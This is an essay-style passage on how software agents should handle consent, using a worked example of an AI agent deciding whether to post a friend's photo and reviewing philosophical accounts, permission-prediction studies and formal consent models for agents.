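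A better objection to retrospective consent comes from Renzo's own view that consent should guide what others do. Ben's decision next week can't guide what Alice does tonight. If that decision could still make her post permissible, her agent would have a reason to post whenever it predicted that he would agree later, and he would lose the chance to decide beforehand. Next week, however, Ben can consent to her leaving the picture up from then on, because she will still be doing that.

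### Act, ask or abstain

Bolinger and Dougherty both hold that whether one needs to ask depends on how bad a mistake would be, and Dougherty also considers the burden of asking. Designers of helpful software have weighed similar considerations for decades. In a lecture on when systems should take the initiative, Mutlu traces this approach to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that a system should weigh the expected benefits of acting against the expected drawbacks. Horvitz tested his principles in an email assistant that decided when to offer help with scheduling meetings. A badly timed offer from such an assistant annoys its user, but posting a picture without consent wrongs someone other than the user.

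The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *p* be the probability that Ben consents. Posting the picture with his consent is worth 1, and posting it without his consent costs 20, whatever pleasure Alice gets from it. Asking him costs 0.1 in bother and delay, and he answers truthfully. The expected value of each option is then:

- **Act** (post without asking): *p* − 20(1 − *p*)
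- **Ask** (and post only if he says yes): *p* − 0.1
- **Abstain** (leave the picture alone): 0

| Probability of consent | Act | Ask | Abstain | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −18.95 | −0.05 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.5 | −9.5 | 0.4 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.995 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0 | Act and ask are equal |
| 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.899 | 0 | Act |

Asking is better than abstaining when *p* is above 0.1. Below that, Ben is so likely to refuse that the message isn't worth sending. Acting is better than asking only when *p* is above 0.995, because only then is the expected loss from a wrong, 20(1 − *p*), smaller than the loss from sending a message.

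If the agent had no way to ask, acting would be better than abstaining once its confidence that it has consent exceeded about 95.2%. Being able to ask raises that threshold to 99.5%, which is close to what Bolinger says about stronger signals that are easy to get. The threshold also depends on the stakes, as Dougherty suggests. It falls to 95% if the loss from a wrong is 2 instead of 20, and rises to 99.99% if the loss is 1,000. If asking involves no loss, acting without asking is never better, however sure the agent is.

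The answers may be unreliable. Suppose that one time in a hundred when Ben is unwilling, the agent still receives a yes, perhaps from his brother. Asking is then worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.25, up from 0.1, because a false yes can lead the agent to commit a wrong that it would have avoided by abstaining. The threshold for acting without asking barely changes.

An agent that acts without asking 10,000 times, each time estimating the probability of consent at exactly 0.995, will wrong roughly 50 people if its estimates are accurate. If the true probability is 0.97, it will wrong roughly 300. Few agents will have enough evidence about one friend and one kind of picture to tell these two probabilities apart, which is a practical reason to ask more often than the threshold alone suggests.

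### What the probability measures

The calculation assumes that there is already a fact about whether Ben consents. On the mental view, there may be. If Ben has seen the picture and made up his mind, asking reveals whether he consents, and *p* is the probability that he decided in favour. On the communicative view, his answer creates the consent. Before he has given any signal, *p* is zero, and acting without asking is always a wrong.

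Asking can still be worthwhile on the communicative view, but its value depends on a different probability, the chance that Ben would say yes if asked. With the same numbers as before, asking is better than abstaining when this chance is above 0.1. Dougherty thinks that acting without communicated consent is a much lesser wrong if the person is willing, so the wrong might be weighted at 2 if Ben is willing and 20 if he is unwilling. Even if the agent were certain that he was willing, it would still do better to abstain than to post unasked.

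The mental view gives the agent less freedom than it seems to. Ben may never have heard of the picture. If so, on Alexander's version he has waived nothing, however easy-going he is, so *p* is close to zero here as well, and the agent's question prompts a decision he hadn't made. The value of *p* could be high for people who don't know what Alice is planning only on a version like Westen's, where preference or indifference can be enough. On any other view, a high figure would be a prediction of what they would say, which is a different justification from actual consent.

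Once a reply arrives from Ben's phone, *p* again has a different meaning under each account. For Bolinger, *p* is roughly the probability that Ben sent the reply and that nothing undermines it. A hybrid account also requires that Ben meant the reply, so *p* is slightly lower.

Two other accounts give further reasons against acting unasked. Keiser holds that taking too great a risk of wronging someone is itself a wrong, so acting unasked at a *p* of 0.6 is worse than the table suggests. Her account changes nothing where the risk is small enough to justify, though it doesn't specify how small that is. Renzo's account makes more difference when *p* is high. He thinks that Alice owes even a willing Ben an explanation or apology if she posts without responding to his decision. If explaining herself afterwards would be as much trouble as asking, asking is better at every probability below certainty,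 because she would have to write to him anyway.

### Whether a claim can be a cost

Many philosophers would reject the calculation whatever numbers it used. They would say that Alice should not weigh Ben's claim against the fun of posting. On Tadros's account of duties, she should not even regard posting as an option. If the calculation counts a wrong as −20, a benefit of 21 would seem to justify it, and a popular enough picture might provide that benefit.

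The calculation is less open to this objection than it looks, because it gives no credit for what Alice gains by posting against Ben's will. Her benefit therefore doesn't affect the choice between posting and asking, and even if the picture were worth 1,000 to her, the agent would still need to be 99.5% sure before posting without asking. If the calculation did give her credit for a posting that wronged Ben, any benefit above 19.9 would make it better to post without asking, even if he was certain to refuse. Leaving such benefits out is one way to keep them from outweighing his claim.

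This answer is incomplete because the benefit still matters when the agent can't ask. If the picture were worth 1,000, the agent could post it at any probability above about 0.02. Anyone who finds that unacceptable will want a minimum probability that applies however much Alice would benefit.

The minimum can't be 1, because a rule that required certainty would forbid every act that needs consent. Even after Ben says yes, there is some chance that his brother typed it. *Duty and Doubt* notes that deontologists, who believe in duties that good consequences can't simply outweigh, had offered no systematic account of how to decide under doubt, and sets out to develop one.

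A fixed minimum probability of consent has its own problem, which Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised in a debate about killing under uncertainty. Suppose the minimum is 0.995, and the agent has pictures of 200 different people, each of whom consents with a probability of 0.996. The agent may post any one of the pictures. But if the probabilities are independent, posting them all has about a 55% chance of wronging at least one person. It seems impermissible to post them all, even though each posting is permissible on its own.

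In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that rights belong to individual people, not to collections of them. Ben can insist that the agent be sufficiently sure of his consent. The agent's posting pictures of 199 strangers as well gives him no further complaint, and the group is not a person with a claim of its own that the agent could violate. This is a convincing account of what the agent owes Ben.

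It is less satisfying as advice to a company about to release the agent to the public. At 0.995, the company is practically certain that 10,000 postings made without asking will wrong somebody, and it can prevent this by having the agent ask. On the numbers above, one wrong is as bad as the bother of 200 messages. That may be reasonable for a dull party picture, but it is hard to believe for the picture of Ben in his hospital gown.

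The errors may also repeatedly affect the same people. An agent that has learned from Alice's friends that nearly everyone likes party pictures will mostly be wrong about people with unusual reasons to avoid being seen, such as someone hiding from a violent relative. Bolinger makes a similar point about bad conventions. If people are never held liable for blameless mistakes, the victims are less secure than everyone else merely because others are more likely to misjudge them.

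## When nobody can be asked

Suppose again that Ben is missing, and that the only good picture for the search shows him in his hospital bed. Alice's agent can't reach him to ask whether it may post the picture. Most people would tell it to post, because Ben would surely agree. But he hasn't agreed, and it isn't obvious how what he would decide could release Alice from a duty that only he can waive.

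People often call this implied consent, but they also use that phrase for ordinary consent inferred from someone's conduct. In an example from Simons, a magician asks for a volunteer to get into a box, and a man raises his hand, walks to the stage and steps in. He never says that the magician may shut him inside, but his actions make it clear that he is willing.

Tacit consent is consent given through a silence that has a meaning. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term for board members' silence when the chair asks for objections to next Thursday. In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) apply the legal categories of consent to robots. They describe a taxi driver whose passenger says nothing when he takes an unusual route through a part of town that she associates with past trauma. Unlike the chair, he hasn't asked her anything, so he can't treat her silence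 as an answer. Sarathy et al. think he should notice signs of reluctance, such as closed eyes, and consider another route.

With presumed consent, the actor knows that the other person hasn't agreed, and relies on what she would say if he could ask her. Hypothetical consent under idealised conditions relies on what she would say if she were also better informed or more rational. Political philosophers use hypothetical consent to argue that a state has authority over people who have never accepted it, because they would if they were rational.

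The volunteer and the board members have made a decision, and the only risk is that someone misreads it, but Ben may not have made one. If Alice's agent stored all of these cases as "implied consent", it couldn't later tell whether Ben had made a decision or the agent had made it for him.

### When a presumption is enough

Feinberg called presumed consent "dispositional" because it depends on a person's disposition to agree. He thought it was no substitute for asking when asking would take little trouble or time. In a passage that Simons quotes, he allowed someone to rely on it only under three conditions.

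1. The evidence that B would consent is overwhelmingly strong.
2. A has no opportunity to ask B in the time available.
3. A's action is necessary to avert a serious loss or harm, not merely to secure a benefit for B.

If A meets all three, B has no grievance afterwards.

American tort law has a similar rule for urgent cases, the emergency doctrine. A 2017 draft of the *Restatement Third* protects people who act to prevent or reduce a risk to someone else's life or health. They must reasonably believe that the action is necessary, that the risk substantially outweighs that person's interest in avoiding the contact, and that there is no time to get consent from the person or anyone with authority to give it. They must also have no reason to believe that the person would have refused.

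The doctrine covers fewer cases than Feinberg's conditions, under which a serious loss could include losing a house. It also requires less evidence, since the actor need only have no reason to expect a refusal. This difference in evidence rarely matters in a hospital, because even doctors who know nothing about an unconscious stranger know that nearly everyone wants to live.

Simons applies the doctrine to a man who stops in the middle of a street to read a text message. A bystander sees a car coming and tackles him, breaking his arm. The bystander is not liable, and the tackle also meets Feinberg's conditions. The verdict would be different if the bystander had reason to expect a refusal. For example, if the man were a stunt performer rehearsing a near miss and the bystander had just walked past the film crew, the bystander could not claim that the man would have welcomed the tackle.

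Sarathy and colleagues imagine a robot in the bystander's position. In experiments, people have generally preferred robots to approach them from the front, but someone in the path of a car would presumably accept a push from behind. A robot that always followed the general preference would let the car hit her.

The sleeping camper is a harder case for Feinberg. One of two acquaintances on a camping trip falls asleep by the fire. He starts to shiver as it burns down, and the other puts a sleeping bag over him. She could have woken him to ask, and he was only cold, so she fails two of Feinberg's conditions. The emergency doctrine probably doesn't cover her either, yet it would be absurd for him to sue.

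Simons explains the case with a broader rule of presumed consent, also from the draft *Restatement*. The actor must have no reason to believe that the person would have refused, and must also be *justified* in going ahead without actual consent. Minor contacts for the other person's benefit can be justified, and so can customary contacts for the actor's own benefit, such as tapping a stranger on the shoulder in a cinema to ask her to turn off her phone. Simons warns that without the justification requirement, a doctor could treat patients according to reliable estimates of what typical patients want, even when she could easily ask them.

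This requirement is sensible but vague, and it makes presumed consent look more like a list of things people may do to one another than like consent. The legal scholar Scott Hershovitz, whom Simons quotes, makes a similar point about tapping someone on the shoulder on a street corner. He says you should believe that you don't need the person's permission, not that you have it.

Hershovitz seems right about the tap, but people's wishes still matter. If the camper had said before falling asleep that he hated anyone touching him, his companion should have left him alone or woken him. In the tackle case, too, whether the man objected makes a difference under both Feinberg's conditions and the tort doctrine, so presumed consent depends on more than whether there is an emergency.

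Posting Ben's picture meets Feinberg's conditions as long as nothing suggests that he is hiding from someone. But the action must be *necessary*, and the search party needs only Ben's face, so the agent should crop out the hospital gown. Once he is safe, the agent can ask him whether to leave the picture up, and it should take it down unless he agrees.

### No consent at all

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that counterfactual consent, meaning what people would have agreed to, is "not some pale form of consent" but no consent at all. He was replying to John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them in a fair initial situation, and to Richard Posner, who had used a similar argument to defend court decisions that maximise wealth.

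His objection is strong if consent is a normative power, since a power changes nothing until someone uses it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water. If you are thirsty, water that would have been there in other circumstances does not help you.

Enoch thinks Dworkin's objection succeeds only in some cases. He asks why actual consent matters in a given case, and then whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. We want water because it quenches thirst, and hypothetical water doesn't. But we want consent for at least two reasons, which Enoch calls sovereignty and non-alienation.

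Sovereignty is having the last word on matters that are ours to decide. Enoch describes asking his daughter for the salt at dinner, which she sometimes refuses to pass because she worries about his health. Salt is not central to his life, but it is his body and his dinner. Dworkin is right in this case that if Enoch has decided to have the salt, it doesn't matter what he would have decided in other circumstances.

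Non-alienation is being able to live by the commitments one identifies with. Enoch compares two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion to survive and would both refuse it if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist, who would refuse for religious reasons. The other is terrified of needles, and may well wish he weren't. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the patient who fears needles. He finds treating the Christian Scientist at least more troubling, though he isn't sure it would be wrong. What each patient would have said, and why, explains the difference. Sovereignty can't explain it, because neither patient can decide anything while unconscious.

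Simons finds this argument somewhat persuasive but doubts that the difference is large enough to make one transfusion permissible and the other not. He also thinks the law should treat the patients alike if there is adequate proof that both would refuse in all circumstances. If the anxious patient has signed a form objecting to transfusions, a doctor who knowingly ignores it should be liable for battery.

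Enoch could accept that verdict, because the patient actually refused in advance by signing the form. He and Simons would still disagree about a patient who has signed nothing but whose family all know he would refuse. For the law, Simons's position seems safer, since a doctor who is allowed to decide which of a patient's wishes are really his own has a great deal of power over him. Enoch himself grants that we may not want the state to make such judgments.

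Another objection is that hypothetical consent doesn't help explain why an act is permissible. An ordinary unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live. Her wish to live then seems to make the transfusion permissible, and the fact that she would have agreed adds nothing. Enoch replies with an analogy from chemistry. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and if an effect in the body requires only that the substance dissolve, its solubility explains the effect better than its particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might agree because she fears death, loves life or wants to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor needn't know which.

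This is a good reply when the condition is "if she were conscious". Enoch concedes that it may be weaker when the condition is "if he were rational", because we may then be asking what there is good reason to accept, not what this person would accept. An agent would have this problem if it posted a party picture because Ben would agree "if he could see how good he looks". It would be treating Alice's opinion of the picture as his.

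### The porch and the hurricane

A person may also make a decision but have no way to communicate it. Renzo discusses an example from Gerver's *Inferring Consent Without Communication* (2020). Katya's neighbour is abroad when a hurricane is about to hit his house. To save his porch, she would have to go onto his property and prop it up. He has heard about the hurricane but can't contact her. Katya knows how much people care about their porches, so she infers that he has decided to let her onto his property, or at least would like to. He can work out that she will infer this.

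Gerver holds that consent requires common knowledge. For Katya to enter with her neighbour's consent, she must know that he permits it, and he must know that she knows. But Gerver argues that people can sometimes get this knowledge without communicating, by inferring it from facts about the world other than anyone's behaviour.

On Renzo's account, Katya lacks full consent because she has seen no sign of a decision. If the neighbour decided on a whim that he would rather lose the porch than have anyone on his land, Katya would still make the same inference and prop up the porch. So even if he has decided to let her in, she is responding to what people generally want and not to his decision. Renzo accepts that she should probably save the porch, but denies that doing so is consensual behaviour.

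He maintains this even if inferences would be more accurate than signs in the long run. He argues that autonomy is primarily something to respect, not promote, so we may not disregard one person's decision just because our method gets more people's decisions right overall.

Suppose 1,000 people own porches in the path of the hurricane, and 990 of them want their neighbours to save their porches while 10 don't. A forecast that every owner consents is wrong 10 times. A signalling system that reverses 3% of messages is wrong about 30 times, so the forecast is more accurate. But acting on the forecast overrides all 10 refusals, and nothing those owners decide can change that. The signals would override fewer than one refusal on average, and nearly all their errors would leave a willing owner's porch unprotected.

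The example supports Renzo's conclusion, but it also suggests a simpler reason for it, which is that relying on the forecast leads to the worse kind of mistake. A better forecaster might avoid that mistake. If Katya knew her neighbour well enough to foresee even his whims, her inference would change whenever his decision did. Renzo could answer that she would still be responding to his character and not to a sign of his decision, but it is less clear why the neighbour should mind.

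Some people would mind Katya not asking them if she could have asked. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Even if you predict his answer perfectly, you don't have his permission to take the book. I think this is the best argument against relying on accurate predictions, because it applies even if the predictions are always right. It has little force against Katya, since her neighbour can hardly resent her for not asking when she had no way to ask.

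### Models that predict permission

Researchers have begun to build models that predict what people would permit, mainly for cases where software could ask but would have to ask too often. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that an agent may need many pieces of personal data for a single task, and that constant requests would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They showed 205 people in the United States imaginary tasks. For each piece of data, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a one-time yes or no, after which the agent should ask again.

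The model combined a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with a program that looked for patterns among people who had made similar decisions. The language model read each person's earlier decisions and what they had said about themselves. Wu and colleagues tested the combined model on 7,563 decisions by 181 people, using questions they had held back from training.

| Decisions predicted | Accuracy |
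|---|---|
| All, using each person's full history | 85.1% |
| The 25.9% on which the model was most confident | 94.4% |
| All, using history from one to four tasks | 77.7% |
| All, using no history | 66.9% |
| Those about payment details | 59.1% |
| Those of one person whose answers varied greatly by subject | 49.0% |

People had agreed to share in 5,244 of these decisions, so a program that always predicted yes would have been right 69.3% of the time. That is slightly better than the model did without any history, though the program would have got every refusal wrong. With full history, the model predicted a yes for 15.2% of the refusals, or roughly 350 of them, and about 7% of its predicted yeses were refusals. On payment details it mostly erred towards caution, predicting a refusal for 87.5% of the requests that people had granted. Even the model's most confident predictions fall short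 of the 99.5% that Alice's agent needed to post the party picture without asking.

The participant whose decisions the model predicted with 49.0% accuracy illustrates Renzo's argument well. This person was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home, but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social life. Those decisions are easy to understand, but Wu and colleagues think the model carried patterns over from one group of topics to the other, so its predictions followed the person's general habits and missed the actual decisions.

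A newer language model would probably make fewer mistakes, since o3-mini dates from early 2025, but greater accuracy wouldn't fix a problem with what the test measured. Wu and colleagues tested only whether the model could predict "always share" and "never share" answers. When the task needed the data, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time on average and "never" 10.7%, so more than half of their answers told the agent to ask again next time. Participants who gave that answer resemble the colleague with the book. Many of them would say yes again, but a model that predicted this correctly and shared their data without asking would be ignoring their instruction to ask.

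Wu and colleagues recommend automating only confident predictions, handing uncertain ones back to the user, and letting users revoke permissions. This would reduce the errors. But the model's confidence is about what the user would answer, and someone may want the agent to ask even when the answer is obvious.

People's answers may also be poor evidence of what they would permit if they understood the request. In one study, when participants wrongly believed a task needed certain data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A model trained on such decisions will learn to repeat the mistakes. Its designers could have it predict what people would say if they were better informed, but it would then rely on idealised hypothetical consent, and the designers would have to decide what counts as better informed.

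*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) reports a similar experiment on smartphone apps. The researchers collected 307 short statements of people's privacy preferences and 14,682 decisions about what apps could access. Language models agreed with the majority's decision in up to 86% of cases, and could also steer users towards safer behaviour. Both results are useful, but neither measures how well the models follow individual decisions. If 60% of people would grant a request, a model that always gives the majority's answer overrides the other 40%. Steering people towards safer choices may improve their decisions, but it doesn't show that the model can predict what they would have decided themselves.

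Both experiments concern people's control over their own data, whereas Ben's picture is on someone else's phone. He has given Alice's agent no history of decisions and no statement of his preferences, so it would have even less information than Wu and colleagues' model had without any history, since their participants had at least described their age, education and attitudes to privacy. When Ben is at home with his phone, a prediction can still help the agent decide which pictures to ask him about.

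## Computational models of consent for software agents

To ask Ben about a picture, Alice's agent must be able to work out that Ben is the person to ask, exactly what to ask him to permit, and what his answer would change. Most software tracks very little of this. The consent managers behind cookie banners, for example, record which boxes a visitor ticked and share the answers with other websites, but they can't work out whether a new action needs consent, or whose.

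Singh would design the agent together with its social setting, which he calls a *sociotechnical system*. This is a small society of people and organisations, the software agents that help them, and the norms (laws as well as customs) that apply to them all. Alice, her friends and the photo app could form one. The designers must choose norms for the app that lead to as few unethical outcomes as possible, as judged by the people with a stake in it. They must also build agents that follow those norms and respect those people's values.

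Singh thinks AI researchers will learn little about responsible agents from trolley problems, in which someone has to choose whom a runaway trolley will kill. Those are one-off choices whose consequences are known in advance. Alice's agent, by contrast, makes choices about pictures every week, can't be sure how Ben will react, and can usually ask him.

### Nine criteria and three standards

Singh lists nine criteria for consent and groups them using a theory by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to Habermas, anyone who communicates something makes three claims to validity: that it is true, that they have the appropriate beliefs and intentions, and that it is justified in its social context. Singh calls these claims objective, subjective and practical. The table applies them to Ben's yes.

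| Standard | Criterion | What it requires of Ben's yes |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | He communicates it |
| Objective | Free will | Nobody coerces him |
| Subjective | Truth | His beliefs about the posting are true and complete |
| Subjective | Capacity | He is mentally fit to decide |
| Subjective | Cognition | He has the right beliefs and intentions |
| Subjective | Attention | He is using his mental faculties |
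| Practical | Statutes | He meets legal requirements, such as a minimum age |
| Practical | Power | Alice does not subjugate him |
| Practical | Honesty | Alice does not mislead him |

Singh hopes this will reconcile the mental and communicative views, because he thinks the dispute arises from confusing different standards of meaning. The two views disagree about two cases. Ben's silent yes meets the subjective standard but isn't visible. His slip of the tongue is visible, but he doesn't intend what he says. If consent must meet all nine criteria, he consents in neither case, and Singh's account is a hybrid with added conditions of validity. If each standard has its own kind of validity, the slip is valid objectively but invalid subjectively, and Alice still doesn't know whether she wrongs Ben by posting the picture. Singh doesn't say which standard should take priority when they conflict,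 so he classifies both sides' conditions but doesn't settle the dispute.

Some of the sorting into objective and practical criteria is also debatable. Coercion and deception are both things one person does to another, yet free will counts as an objective criterion and honesty as a practical one. The truth criterion is too strict, because nobody's beliefs are complete and because it would prevent Ben from consenting to let Alice surprise him.

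The list is more useful as a guide to what software can check. The app's log can show that a message came from Ben's phone, and an age record can show that he is old enough. Neither can show whether he was paying attention, and Alice's dishonesty may become known only if someone catches her.

Singh's paper outlines a research programme and contains no algorithms. He wants methods for proving that agents give consent when they should and respect other people's refusals, which is part of the prospective view he found missing. He also wants designers to treat consent as a requirement from the start, and agents to discuss it with their users in a way that is "explicit yet not tedious". He hopes to bring ethics and law closer together, because he thinks the law relies too heavily on what people say, even though someone desperate may say yes to almost anything.

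### A formal model

*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) describes consent precisely enough for an agent to reason about it. The paper illustrates its model with a case from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures. The first version of Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature suggested who was in users' photos. Facebook allegedly broke an Illinois privacy law by storing biometric data from the faces without consent.

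In the model, everyone has sovereignty over certain resources, meaning that they have legal or moral rights over them. The user has sovereignty over her account and her photo. Standing norms prohibit everyone else from doing anything that affects these resources, so at first Facebook may not scan the photo, store biometric data from it or delete the account. Each instance of consent then has five parts:

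- the *giver*, who is the user
- the *receiver*, which is Facebook
- a set of *norms* that they agree on
- the receiver's *stated goal*, which is to suggest a tag
- the *action*, which is to scan the photo

When the receiver has asked for consent, the norms must include an authorisation and a commitment. The authorisation allows Facebook to scan the photo from when the user uploads it until she deletes her account. The commitment requires Facebook to suggest a tag if it scans the photo. The giver and receiver can also agree on further norms. For example, someone who lends a friend a car for moving house might forbid him to park it outside his current home because the neighbourhood is dangerous.

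The authorisation is newer than the standing prohibition on scanning, so it takes priority. The authorisation doesn't mention storing biometric data, so storing it remains prohibited. Apeiron and colleagues use this to explain that Facebook did wrong by storing the data when it had at most permission to scan.

They define consent as an action that removes the "normative consequences" of infringing a norm that protects someone's sovereignty. This definition sounds more like Cornell's forgiveness in advance, where the act stays wrong but nobody will complain. Their algorithms fit the waiver account better, because once the user has authorised an action, it is no longer prohibited.

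An instance of consent is always in one of seven states. Apart from Negotiating and Active, they are all final.

| State | How the Facebook example reaches it |
|---|---|
| Negotiating | Facebook asks to scan the photo and collect biometric data, and they discuss terms |
| Deferred | The user allows only scanning, and Facebook refuses that condition |
| Active | The user allows only scanning, and Facebook accepts |
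| Unrealised | The user deletes her account before Facebook scans the photo |
| Renegotiate | The user changes her settings before Facebook scans the photo |
| Honoured | Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and stores no biometric data |
| Violated | Facebook scans the photo but doesn't suggest a tag |

Four algorithms move an instance through these states.

1. *Finding whom to ask.* The agent looks up who owns the resource. It needs no consent if it owns the resource itself or the owner has already authorised the action. A user can therefore delete her own account without asking anyone, but Facebook must ask her before it scans her photo.
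2. *Asking.* The agent states its goal and negotiates with the owner. If they agree on norms, the consent becomes Active. Otherwise it becomes Deferred.
3. *Deciding whether to act.* The agent runs the first algorithm and, if it needs someone's consent, the second. It goes ahead only if the consent is Active, and adds the new norms to the standing ones so that it needn't ask again.
4. *Monitoring.* The agent compares each active consent with what has happened since. It checks whether the consent has expired unused, whether anyone has broken a norm, whether everyone has fulfilled the norms, and finally whether anyone has withdrawn.

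People can also consent without being asked. If hackers take over a user's account, the user might tell Facebook that it may delete the account. Facebook needn't state a goal or commit to anything in return.

With this model, Alice's agent could do more than check whether a box was ticked. If Ben lets Alice show a picture to her friends, the agent can work out that it needs new consent to sell the picture, because a different action or goal makes it a different instance. But the algorithms depend on how someone has described the actions. Scanning and storing are separate in the Facebook example because Apeiron and colleagues listed them separately. If they had listed a single action called "process photo", the same algorithms would have let Facebook keep the biometric data. The designers therefore have to decide what someone's consent covers, which is often the hardest question about it,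 before the agent starts reasoning.

### Where the model gives the wrong answer

Apeiron and colleagues say they follow the hybrid view, on which consent needs both a mental act and behaviour. Yet their first requirement for a model is that behaviour be necessary and sufficient for consent, and none of their model's five parts records what the giver thinks. They mention goals as the mental element, but the goal in the model is the receiver's. So if Ben says yes by a slip of the tongue, his consent is Active in the model, whereas on a hybrid account he hasn't consented.

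The model is therefore communicative, with good reason. Alice's agent can't observe Ben's intentions, and Apeiron and colleagues want to prevent either side from relying on a change of mind the other doesn't know about. But their version is unusually close to a contract. Facebook has to accept the user's terms and make a commitment in return, and either party can withdraw from the agreement. Ordinarily, by contrast, Ben can let Alice post a picture without her promising him anything.

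The required commitment also has strange results. Suppose Ben lets Alice post the hospital picture to raise money for his ward, and nobody donates. Under the model, Alice has violated his consent because she didn't achieve her stated goal. Ben may be disappointed, but she has done exactly what he allowed. He would have a real complaint if she had used the picture to advertise pyjamas, but the model can already cover that case without making success a duty, since the two can agree on a norm against using the picture for anything except fundraising.

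The model also has a timing problem. By its definition, Facebook violates its commitment whenever it has scanned the photo and hasn't suggested a tag, which is briefly the case even when everything works as intended. If the monitoring algorithm runs in that moment, the consent becomes Violated, and since that state is final, suggesting a tag a second later doesn't change it. Giving Facebook a deadline for suggesting the tag would solve this.

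The group photo is harder to handle because Apeiron and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that each resource has one owner, so the first algorithm always returns a single name. If the picture belongs to Alice because she took it, her agent needn't ask anyone. If it belongs to Ben, the agent asks him and ignores Carla. A designer could instead treat each friend's likeness as a separate resource and have the agent post the picture only if it has consent for all of them. That would give every friend a veto, as it should, but the agent would also need to combine their terms. Ben might agree only if Carla stays in the picture, and Carla only if Alice crops her out. In *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, Apeiron (2025) gives the group photo as an example of the multi-person consent that future versions should handle.

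The model's most serious gap is that it has no test of whether consent is valid. If Alice threatens to post a worse picture and Ben gives in, the negotiation has succeeded and his consent is Active. In Sommers's experiment, a surgeon lied about insurance to get a patient to agree to a bunion operation. Under the model, he would have honoured her consent, because he fixed the bunion as agreed. The patient could protect herself by making insurance cover a condition of the authorisation, so that operating without it would be a violation. But this helps only people who think to state their conditions, and it does nothing for someone under threat. Apeiron and colleagues allow for agents that state a different goal from their real one, and they think the model can help identify deception, but none of the four algorithms compares the stated goal with the real one. Singh's criteria of free will,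 power and honesty would be useful as checks that consent must pass before it becomes Active.

Finally, the monitoring algorithm checks only active consents. Once Alice has posted the picture and achieved her goal, Ben's consent becomes Honoured and is no longer active, so if he then asks her to take the picture down, nothing changes in the model. For his request to have an effect, the designer would have to represent leaving the picture up as a separate, continuing action that Ben can stop permitting.

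Most of these faults look repairable. A different limitation, which Apeiron and colleagues count among the main ones, is that they have not yet built the model into a working system or tested it with users. *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis from Utrecht, partly addresses this by simulating the model. In the simulations, agents with three different personas share resources, and the thesis varies their sensitivity to consent to study the effects on each persona and on the whole system. It also presents evidence that large language models can interpret the consent model and reason about it. Simulations can show what happens when artificial agents follow these rules, but testing whether people would accept the verdicts will take a study like the one Apeiron plans, which would compare the model's outcomes with what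 human participants expect. The fundraising example would be a good case to include in that study.

### Recognising a yes

Apeiron and colleagues do not specify how the negotiation in their second algorithm works. It could be a web form or a conversation. For a robot among people, much of the difficulty is telling whether anyone has agreed at all. Sarathy and colleagues discuss this problem using the example of a robot waiter. Diners seldom tell a waiter that he may take their plate. Instead, they put their knife and fork in the "finished" position, push the plate away, or lean back as he approaches. But a diner may also put the knife and fork in that position by accident, and grab the fork when the waiter reaches for the plate.

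What a person consents to depends as much on the setting as on the signal. When a guest arrives at an expensive restaurant, the head waiter comes close and says "May I?", and the guest holds out his arms. He has agreed to let the waiter take his coat but not to a pat-down, although at an airport the same words and gesture might well mean that.

Sarathy and colleagues distinguish signals that grant, deny, withhold, revoke or set conditions on consent. A diner who covers her glass and says "not yet" is withholding consent to more wine, so the waiter should come back later. If she says "no", she is denying consent, or revoking it if she had agreed earlier. If she says "only if it is a 1991 Argentinian Malbec", she is setting a condition. Alice's agent needs the same distinctions for text messages. If Ben writes "not now, I'm driving", the agent should leave the consent in what Apeiron and colleagues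 call the Negotiating state, rather than record a refusal.

The robot must also recognise when it needs consent, and ownership is a poor guide to that. In another example, a patient's visitors bring greeting cards and a takeaway. A cleaner may throw out the empty food containers without asking, but not the cards. The patient owns both, so an agent using Apeiron and colleagues' first algorithm would have to ask about the containers too, unless the patient had already authorised their removal. Sarathy and colleagues attribute the difference to the cleaner's role, since people who let a cleaner in expect them to remove rubbish. They suggest giving robots common-sense knowledge about roles and property, with rules that link particular signals to particular behaviour.

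They take their categories of consent from tort law, and one of them, "constructive" consent, can mislead anyone writing software. It is the implied-in-law consent that Simons now wants to abandon. Their example is a police officer who keeps a driver at the scene of an accident while the driver demands to leave. A robot that classified this as consent would record that the driver had agreed when he was refusing. It should record the justification for keeping him there separately from consent.

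Sarathy and colleagues recommend repeating some of the best-known studies of how people react to robots, this time with consent as one of the variables, because a preference measured in a laboratory may depend on whether the person has agreed to what the robot is doing. They didn't build a robot or run an experiment themselves.

### Agents that accept terms

Alice's agent can also give consent on her behalf, as when it accepts the photo app's new terms. In *Anumati* (Sanskrit for "consent"), Kadaboina (2026) designs a system for agents that accept terms from other agents. Kadaboina had earlier built a system to record which version of a technology company's terms each user had accepted, and when. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records proved that users had accepted the terms, but not that they had understood or kept to them.

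Kadaboina argues that software agents can do better because they can read every clause and consult it again before each action. The system uses three kinds of record:

- The agent offering a service publishes a *policy document*, which sets out its terms clause by clause.
- The agent using the service files a *consent record*, stating for every clause whether it has understood the clause and whether it disputes it.
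- Before each action, the agent using the service files an *adherence event*, which cites the relevant clause and explains why the agent may or may not go ahead.

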